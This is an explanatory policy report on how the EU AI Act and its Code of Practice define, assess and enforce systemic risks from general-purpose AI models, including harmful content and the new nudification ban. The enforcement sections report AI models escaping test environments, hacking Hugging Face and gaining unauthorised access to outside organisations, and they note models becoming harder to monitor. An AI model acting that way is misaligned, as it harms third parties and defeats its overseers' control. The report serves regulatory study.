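# Assessing and Mitigating Systemic Risks, Including Harmful Content, in General-Purpose AI Models

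## What a systemic risk is and what the law asks of developers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single model can draft letters, write software, answer medical questions and, with the right tools, act on the internet on a user's behalf. Because these models have so many uses, their possible harms are hard to list in advance. A model that explains chemistry to students can also explain it to someone planning an attack, and one that writes fluent advertising can write fluent falsehoods as easily. Lawmakers in Europe and in parts of the United States now require developers of the most capable models to identify the large-scale harms their models could cause. The European Union also requires them to reduce those harms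 to an acceptable level.

The EU has set out this duty in the most detail. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing, but one chapter applies to general-purpose models themselves, regardless of how they are used. The Act calls the developers of these models "providers". Their duties began on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date. The law firm WSGR notes that developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

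### The definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" and by how easily others can integrate it into their own systems. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but the Commission uses a rule of thumb of more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Every developer of a model above this threshold must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose models carry "systemic risk".

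Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, so a system at the frontier in 2024 may fall well short of it in 2026.

Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk in one long sentence, and each phrase in it excludes something.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A danger that any small, old or free model poses just as much does not qualify, however serious. This requirement is the main reason harmful content is hard to classify as a systemic risk, since far weaker models can already produce fake intimate images or abusive text.

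A systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market". The wording sounds commercial because the EU adopted the Act largely under its power to regulate the single market, but the impact can come either from the models' reach or from harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, security or society at large. Harm that is only "reasonably foreseeable" also counts, so a developer cannot wait for it to occur before acting.

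Lastly, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer, through the companies that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. If a model readily gives out instructions for an attack, every product built on it may do the same.

### How a model comes under the rules

A regulator could in principle test each new model and compare it with the frontier, but benchmarks are easy to dispute. Article 51 of the Act therefore also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities. A chip performing a thousand trillion of these operations a second would need over 300 years to reach that total, but developers reach it in months by running thousands of chips at once. CSET counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet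 among the models that had passed the threshold by mid-2025.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises on enforcement. An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union is presumed to have wide reach.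 Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reassess it.

A fixed computing threshold is a poor fit for a definition that changes over time, according to the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would carry the systemic-risk duties, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far less capable than the most advanced models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures other than computing power. Developers can already contest the presumption on paper, but the experts also asked for a reliable procedure that is fast enough to be useful to a company with a release date.

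### Four duties

Article 55(1) imposes four obligations on developers of models with systemic risk.

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and this includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, together with the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
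- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and attack.

The duties depend on one another. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces the risk of misuse, but most of that benefit is lost if someone steals the model and trains the refusals away. An evaluation before release is a forecast, which incident reports later confirm or correct.

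The article does not specify how many tests make an evaluation adequate or what level of risk is tolerable.

### The Code of Practice

In response, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, and from here on "the Code" means that chapter. The Commission appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs. They wrote the text over nine months and several drafts, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. The drafters have called the result the best framework of its kind in the world, but concede that it required difficult trade-offs.

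Signing is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only one of the three chapters, on safety and security, in 2025. Meta refused to sign and is the most prominent holdout. Signing does not affect who is bound by Article 55, so Meta owes the same four duties as Google and has to show by other means that it meets them.

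Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Article 55(2) attaches a presumption of conformity to European harmonised standards, the formal technical norms that EU standards bodies issue, so CSET overstated the Code's legal weight when it wrote that adherence brings a "presumption of conformity". Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but this carries less legal weight, and the Code's stated objectives note that adherence is not conclusive evidence. A signatory that ran every kind of test the Code lists, but ran them badly, could still be in breach of the Act. Signing does bring lighter scrutiny. Christoph explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories enjoy increased trust, while companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Act also requires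 the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### The cycle

The Code centres on a loop of four steps, which a developer must complete at least once before placing a model on the market. For example, a company about to release a model that is unusually good at writing and running software would have to complete the loop first.

The company begins by identifying the systemic risks the model could pose. The Code always requires it to consider four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company then analyses each risk. For cyber offence, it reads the research, tests whether the model can break into realistic computer networks, works out how an attack would unfold in practice, and uses the results to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. Next it decides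 whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the estimate with criteria it wrote down beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, tighten security, or both, and start again from identification, because a safeguard can fail or create new problems. Once it judges every risk acceptable, it can release the model.

The company records the criteria and planned safeguards in a standing document, its Safety and Security Framework. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. In a separate report on each model, the company explains to the AI Office why it found the risks acceptable. According to CSET, companies have to publish only summaries, and only under narrow conditions.

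Between full rounds, developers run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves, for instance after a set amount of additional training or before they give the model a new tool. They also watch how people use the model after release. A worrying result from either can oblige them to repeat the whole process.

Developers use three terms when they look for the source of a risk. A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, whether or not anyone wants it to; CSET's example is the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact. An *affordance* is a feature of the model's surroundings that makes actions possible, such as an open internet connection or the absence of a person who checks what the model does. Each calls for a different remedy. More training may change a propensity,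 and an engineer can quickly remove an affordance by cutting the internet connection, but a capability is much harder to remove without damaging related useful skills. Testing capability alone can therefore overstate the risk from a highly capable model in a sealed environment and understate the risk from a less capable one that has a company's passwords.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

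Nobody could enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and can require access to the model for this purpose, including its source code. Article 93 lets it require a company to meet its obligations or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower ceiling of 1% for companies that ignore an information request or deny access to a model, but Article 101 applies the same 3% maximum to those failures.

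Before it requires anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue", in which the company offers commitments that the Commission may make binding. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks on technical compliance.

The Commission still used its formal powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety and security questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give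 outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not reply gets a second request, and after that it risks a fine.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recall as a last resort. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed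 over documents voluntarily, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to answer questions about every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they have since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November). The Commission has also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

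By late November, the only formal steps the Commission had made public were requests for information. It had announced no compulsory evaluations, orders to restrict a model or fines, although it is preparing for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from October that would set a five-year limit for imposing them. Each of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a total of ten.

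Staffing may be the tighter limit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people when the powers took effect. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. A small unit has to take much of what developers report on trust. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, objects that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations and says the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

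### Models that never reach the market

It is also unsettled whether the AI Act applies to a model that its developer uses internally but has not released, or never will release. The summer's incidents exposed this question because models broke out of tests inside the companies that made them.

The Commission says the duties apply before release. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that they last from the start of a model's main training run until the developer retires the model. Article 55(1) supports this view by expressly covering risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code accept that they should take measures both before and after a model is on the market. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory remarks that precede the articles, adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

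The structure of the law counts against this. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built on the idea of placing something on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release. Lawyers in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) rely on this exemption to argue that the incidents lie beyond the AI Office's reach. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The drafters evidently did not consider whether a test counts as "real-world" when the model reached the outside world by accident, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

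If a company later releases a model, the Commission can plausibly hold it to account for how it handled the risks during development, since the duty to assess them before release would otherwise mean little. A model that the company never releases is a harder case. The argument that the law covers it relies on a recital and a voluntary code, which are weak support against two exclusions in the articles themselves. The strongest remedies, such as withdrawing a model from the market, also can't apply to a model that was never on it. The AI Office might still address the problem indirectly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that it examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the promises they made in the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. The Office could also look at incident reporting, where the record is already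 poor. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI filed no report on an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages.

### California's narrower concept

California deals with internal use more directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold.

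SB 53's central concept, "catastrophic risk," is much narrower than systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or the equivalent of a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

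Most harmful content falls outside that definition, regardless of its volume. A model that generates sexual images of thousands of real people without their consent may seriously harm many of them, but no single incident injures 50 people or damages property. Mass-produced falsehoods before an election fall outside it for the same reason. The European definition sets no minimum for casualties or damage, and it mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, so such content can in principle qualify if the risk is specific to the most advanced models.

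## How developers identify systemic risks, and when harmful content counts as one

Developers first identify which risks are systemic, and the later steps of the Code's cycle apply only to those risks. If a company concludes that its model's ability to make fake intimate images is not a systemic risk, the Code does not oblige it to test that ability, decide how much of it is acceptable, or build safeguards against it.

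*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out in Measure 2.1 how developers list systemic risks. Four specified risks go on the list for every model subject to systemic-risk duties. Any other risk must pass a test that follows the definition in Article 3(65) to be included.

### The four specified risks

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls these four risks a "mandatory floor". A company cannot exclude any of them from its list, even for a model that performs badly at chemistry. It can only show later, with evidence, that the risk is small.

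- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is the risk that a model enables an attack or accident of one of these kinds. It includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or significantly increasing the harm they can do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The possible causes include deception by the model, resistance to changes in its goals, self-replication and the autonomous creation of other AI models.
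- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A model might enable them by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing the code that exploits them, or letting a few attackers strike many targets.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. It must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. The Code gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

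All of these definitions except the one for loss of control include the word "significantly". They compare what people can do with the model to what they could do without it, a difference known as uplift.

Harmful manipulation is the risk closest to harmful content, but it is much narrower. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cruel lie about a neighbour is not targeting a large population. A model that mistakenly gives the wrong election date is not strategically distorting anyone's beliefs. Sexual images of a real person may humiliate her without persuading anyone. Most harmful content therefore counts as a systemic risk only if it passes the general test.

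### The test for every other risk

The developer first lists possible systemic risks. It starts from five types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. Signatories "will draw upon" the Code's examples, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to the environment, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The examples also include risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content", specifically including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate images (NCII). A signatory that never considers such content has not followed the measure, although it may still conclude that the risk is not systemic.

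When a company compiles its list of possible systemic risks, it has to consider general research, past incidents, what it knows about its own model and similar ones, and near misses, in which serious harm almost occurred. It also has to consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The AI Office can therefore get every signatory to consider a neglected harm by publishing information about it.

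Next, the developer analyses each candidate risk. The three essential characteristics are the conditions in the legal definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the Union market and propagation at scale. Six others are "contributing" characteristics: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can materialise faster than anyone can respond, it can set off other risks, its damage is hard to reverse, and a few people can cause a disproportionate amount of that damage. The Code does not weight these six or specify how many a risk must have.

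The developer also looks at where the risk comes from. The Code gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. Several entries are relevant to harmful content. The capabilities include those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" and the ability to work with images, audio and video. The propensities include discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's protected interests. The circumstances include the number of users and how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

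Finally, the developer judges which candidates are systemic, without a scoring formula. Signatories agree to interpret any unclear parts of Appendix 1, which contains all these lists, in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the definition in the Act. They also accept the precautionary principle, under which incomplete evidence is no reason to ignore a risk. And they agree to project current adoption rates and research trends forward, so a company should consider the harm its model might do at next year's level of use as well as today's.

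The Code's glossary defines a "model" to include widely used versions and versions with few or no safeguards. A company therefore can't keep intimate images off its list merely because the public version of its model refuses to make them.

### Risk scenarios

For each risk on the final list, Measure 2.2 requires "systemic risk scenarios", which Samwald and colleagues define as scenarios in which the risk might materialise. In a scenario for harmful manipulation, a small group with ordinary paid accounts might use the model to write false reports about closed polling stations, adapt them to 300 towns, and post them under invented names in the last two days before a vote. A useful scenario identifies who acts, what the model contributes, and how its output leads to harm.

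The Code lets developers judge how many scenarios are "appropriate" and how detailed they should be. This choice affects testing, because evaluators trying to draw out a model's full abilities must at least match the skill of the misusers in the scenarios. A developer that imagines only unskilled attackers can therefore justify weaker tests. Scenarios also affect how much work the next model requires, since a developer can claim lighter treatment for a model that is as safe as an earlier one only if it foresees no materially different scenario.

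### Three cases

A first example is a general-purpose model that makes realistic sexual images of real people whenever a user asks. Its impact on fundamental rights is easy to show, since such images violate the dignity and privacy of the people in them. Propagation is also plausible, because an app built on the model can make the same images unless someone blocks them. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, reject a purely economic interpretation of "Union market", because fundamental rights help constitute the market EU law has created. The contested condition is specificity, because much smaller image models can already "undress" a photograph.

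Suppose a model mass-produces falsehoods before an election. If a campaign uses it to target voters with deceptive messages, the risk may count as harmful manipulation and go on the list without passing the general test. A developer could still dispute whether its model significantly improves anyone's ability to deceive, since people could write propaganda before language models existed. If the falsehoods are untargeted, or are the model's mistakes, the general test applies. A threat to democratic processes is easy to foresee, and one model can supply thousands of accounts or products. However, Hacker and colleagues warn that damage to democratic debate may not readily affect the market, so a narrow interpretation of "Union market" would be a greater obstacle here.

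Innocent mistakes are especially hard to classify as a risk specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and its more advanced successor, GPT-4, 29%. If better models make fewer errors, the risk of error is hardly specific to them. But an advanced model may express its remaining errors more persuasively and support them with credible but misleading sources, so readers may be more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" by which such errors could qualify as a systemic risk.

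A model that explains how to make a dangerous pathogen is the simplest case procedurally, because CBRN risk is always on the list. The risk would probably pass the general test too, since an epidemic would have a significant impact and a more capable model can help with more of the difficult steps. People disagree about how much a model adds to what textbooks, search engines and specialised software already provide, and a developer has to answer that question when it analyses the risk.

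Another limit of the rules is that the systemic-risk duties can apply to a chatbot that explains one step of a biological attack but not to a specialised tool that helps design the protein. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examined ESM3, a protein-design model whose smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and other researchers doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. ESM3 falls outside the duties however much risk it adds, because it works with protein sequences and structures. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text.

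The contributing characteristics do not separate the three cases as sharply as specificity does.

| Characteristic | Intimate images on request | Mass-produced election falsehoods | Pathogen instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Weakly for still images, perhaps more for video | Yes, if better models deceive or automate better | Yes |
| Grows with reach | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a few determined users are enough |
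| Materialises fast | Yes | Yes, especially just before a vote | Slow to prepare, but an outbreak can spread quickly |
| Sets off other risks | Less clearly | Possibly, through lost trust in elections | Yes |
| Hard to reverse | Yes, because copies stay online | Yes, once people have voted | Yes |
| Few people, large effect | Yes, one user can target many victims | Yes | Yes |

Intimate images have most of the six contributing characteristics, so there would be a strong case for listing them if those characteristics alone decided the matter. If they don't qualify, it is because they fail a single essential condition.

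### The argument from weaker models

The case against treating harmful content as systemic runs as follows.

1. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models.
2. A risk that small or older models pose to the same degree is not specific to those capabilities.
3. Small and older models can already make much harmful content.
4. Therefore, the risk from such content is not systemic.

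The requirement of specificity comes from Article 3(65). The experts who led the drafting of the Code call it the core of the definition. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, they asked the Commission to announce that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

Hacker and colleagues do not think a capability counts as high-impact under current law if weaker models share it, though they would welcome a more open definition. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and Article 51 links them to benchmarks and computing power. Those links would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. If every capability of the most advanced models counted, writing text and generating images would too, and much harmful content would qualify.

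The word "specific" is harder to pin down. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Hacker and colleagues interpret a risk as specific if that combination is significantly higher for the most advanced models than for weaker ones. They compare levels of risk because almost no category would qualify if weaker models could not pose it at all. Older models can also give some help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, yet the Code puts both on every developer's list. Comparing levels therefore fits the Code better than excluding every risk that weaker models share, and it supports the second premise. One harsh consequence is that a grave harm does not count if all models pose it equally.

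A developer has to show that its own model adds little to the probability or severity of the harm, which may be true for some kinds of content but not others. Showing that a small model can also make harmful content is not enough, because the small model may not create the same degree of risk.

Advanced models might add more harm because they can make more realistic fakes, and a convincing fake can do more damage than a crude one. This argument is weak for still images, because Hacker and colleagues cite documented harm from "nudification" with image models that are well behind the frontier. Once a fake is good enough to humiliate someone, further realism changes little. Video may be different. According to Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material online, counted more than 260 times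 as many AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as in the year before. A jump of that size suggests that better or easier tools made a difference. The figure does not show that the most advanced general-purpose models produced the videos, and a developer would need to know that before drawing a conclusion about its own model.

The reply based on scale is stronger, at least for falsehoods. A small model can write a false news story, but an advanced one may be able to plan a campaign, adapt the story to each audience, operate the accounts and respond to critics with little human help. The Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, supports this point by including a model's autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk. Autonomy adds less to the risk from intimate images, since a simple program can run a small image model thousands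 of times.

A popular model can do more harm than an obscure one, but popularity alone does not make a risk systemic under Article 3(65). Reach is one way for a risk to have a significant impact on the market, but the risk must also be specific to advanced capabilities. Other official texts give reach a larger role. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The European Commission accepts in its published answers on general-purpose models that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the Commission's collection of external research, gives bias as an example of a risk that becomes relevant when many people use a model, whether or not the model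 is among the most advanced.

These texts create a real difficulty for the argument. If the Commission designated a model because of its reach, but only risks specific to the frontier counted, the developer would have little to assess beyond the four specified risks and would not have to assess the risks that prompted the designation. Still, a recital, a set of answers and a study cannot remove a condition from an article of the Act. They are stronger evidence that the law is inconsistent than that reach is enough.

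The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 110* lists "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose. Harmful content can therefore count as a systemic risk, though the recital does not establish that all such content does. The recital also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, which is consistent with an interpretation based on levels of risk. Harmful content can be systemic where more advanced models make the harm significantly worse.

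The argument is therefore persuasive for still intimate images, where small models already cause nearly all the harm that a large one could. It is much weaker for automated and targeted falsehoods. For video and cloned voices, a developer would have to compare its new model with freely available older ones. It could give them all the same requests and measure how often they comply, how convincing the results are and how much effort each result takes.

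Even under a careful comparison, a risk may become less "specific" to frontier models as more people suffer from it. This can happen when small models improve, making the harm more common while the frontier models' advantage shrinks. Hacker and colleagues identify a similar problem for whole models, which can lose their systemic status when rivals overtake them, even though they are as dangerous as before.

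### How the drafters split the difference

The drafters and those who advised them disagreed about what developers should have to assess. Civil-society groups wanted the Code to require developers to assess documented harms to fundamental rights, which already affect many vulnerable people, as well as more speculative dangers. Others wanted developers to focus on extreme risks to society or to human survival. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension over this during the negotiations, and note that a wider list of risks would have made the costs to developers more uncertain and harder to calculate.

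The final text is a compromise. It lists fundamental rights among the five types of risk, and discrimination, CSAM and NCII among its examples. None of them is a specified risk, although the definition of harmful manipulation mentions effects on fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap, because it is uncertain whether developers and the AI Office will consider such harms in practice.

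Those who favored a narrow reading had the better legal argument, since the drafters had no power to delete "specific to the high-impact capabilities" from the Act. There is also a practical case for focusing scarce expertise on dangers that only a few companies can create. But the compromise lets each company decide whether a harm warrants a costly assessment, and a company saves money by deciding that it doesn't. This conflict of interest is most serious for harms to people's rights, because the victims are often not the company's customers.

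Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act to define systemic risk by the scale and nature of the harm, without reference to the most advanced models. The Act would specify separately which models carry the heavier duties. Lawmakers could still exempt small companies or set a threshold for computing power, but this would be an explicit choice about whom to regulate and would not imply that weaker models cannot cause large-scale harm.

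### What other EU law covers

Harmful content that fails the systemic-risk test may still be illegal or regulated. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has its own concept of systemic risk, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They must assess and reduce four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health and minors. The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to affect the Union market. Such a platform therefore poses a systemic risk under the DSA if it is full of fake intimate images, even if they were all made with an old, small image model.

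The DSA does not regulate AI models as such. If someone uses a stand-alone program to make a false video and posts it on a large social network, the network has duties under the DSA but the model's developer does not. The DSA and the AI Act overlap when a company builds a model into its own platform, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok on the social network X. Recital 118 of the AI Act then presumes that the company's DSA work fulfils the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this only if the company assesses the model and the platform together, because a recommendation algorithm can spread one harmful output to millions of people.

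For sexual images, the EU has gone further than risk assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, regardless of consent.

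A company may not place a system on the market if it is intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general tool if the prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways to get around them. The company must also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. Individuals and organisations that use a system professionally break the rule only if they use it for the purpose of making the material, so generating an image by accident is not a violation.

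The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions of adults or nude images of people who are not identifiable. It also makes an exception for CSAM where national law recognises a legal justification, and the regulation's recitals give adversarial testing of a system's compliance as one example. A company that wants to test its filters against CSAM therefore still has to check the law of each country where it does so.

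The ban applies however capable the model is, so a free app that runs a small model from 2022 can break it, even though its developer would have no systemic-risk duties. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 15 million euros or 3% for neglecting systemic risks under Article 101. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how such apps reach people through their services.

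Lawmakers adopted the ban quickly. *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that member states added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole set of amendments. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, called intimate images made without consent "a systemic harm being industrialised by AI". He was using "systemic" in its everyday sense, and Parliament did not need to settle whether the harm met the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), because a prohibition does not depend on that definition.

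European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights organisations, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and ignored the review process that Article 112 of the Act already provided. It also complains that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

No equivalent ban covers false content, and a general one would be hard to reconcile with freedom of expression. The Act relies on labels instead. Since 2 December, the duty to label AI-generated and AI-manipulated content has also covered systems already on the market, with exceptions that include clearly artistic or satirical works. A label can tell viewers that a video is synthetic, but not whether its claims are true, and people trying to deceive voters have a strong reason to remove the label.

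The new ban's effect will depend largely on how regulators interpret "reasonable and adequate". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the two prohibitions and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

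## Expert surveys and risk models

Once a developer has identified a risk, it has to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. An insurer can do this for car accidents by counting past claims, but there are no past cases of someone starting an epidemic with a model's help.

A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a disaster were the same every year, three years without one would rule out only yearly chances above about 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The chance also changes, because each generation of models can do more than the last.

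*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early attempts to quantify AI risk have to rely heavily on expert elicitation, the structured collection of specialists' judgements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same method for accidents at power plants, but its experts have more data to draw on because plant operators have decades of failure records for individual pumps and valves.

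### What the Code requires

Measure 3.1 of the Code requires developers to gather "model-independent information", or evidence that doesn't come from testing their own model. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts of computing trends and expert panels, as well as interviews and consultations with lay people, including vulnerable groups. Developers decide how far to search, but they must use what they find when designing their tests. For example, if virologists say that the hardest part of an attack is growing the pathogen, quizzing the model about the pathogen's genome will reveal little about the risk.

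Under Measure 3.3, the developer models the risk, starting from the scenarios it has already written. The method must be at least "state-of-the-art", but the Code does not specify a method. Measure 3.4 requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

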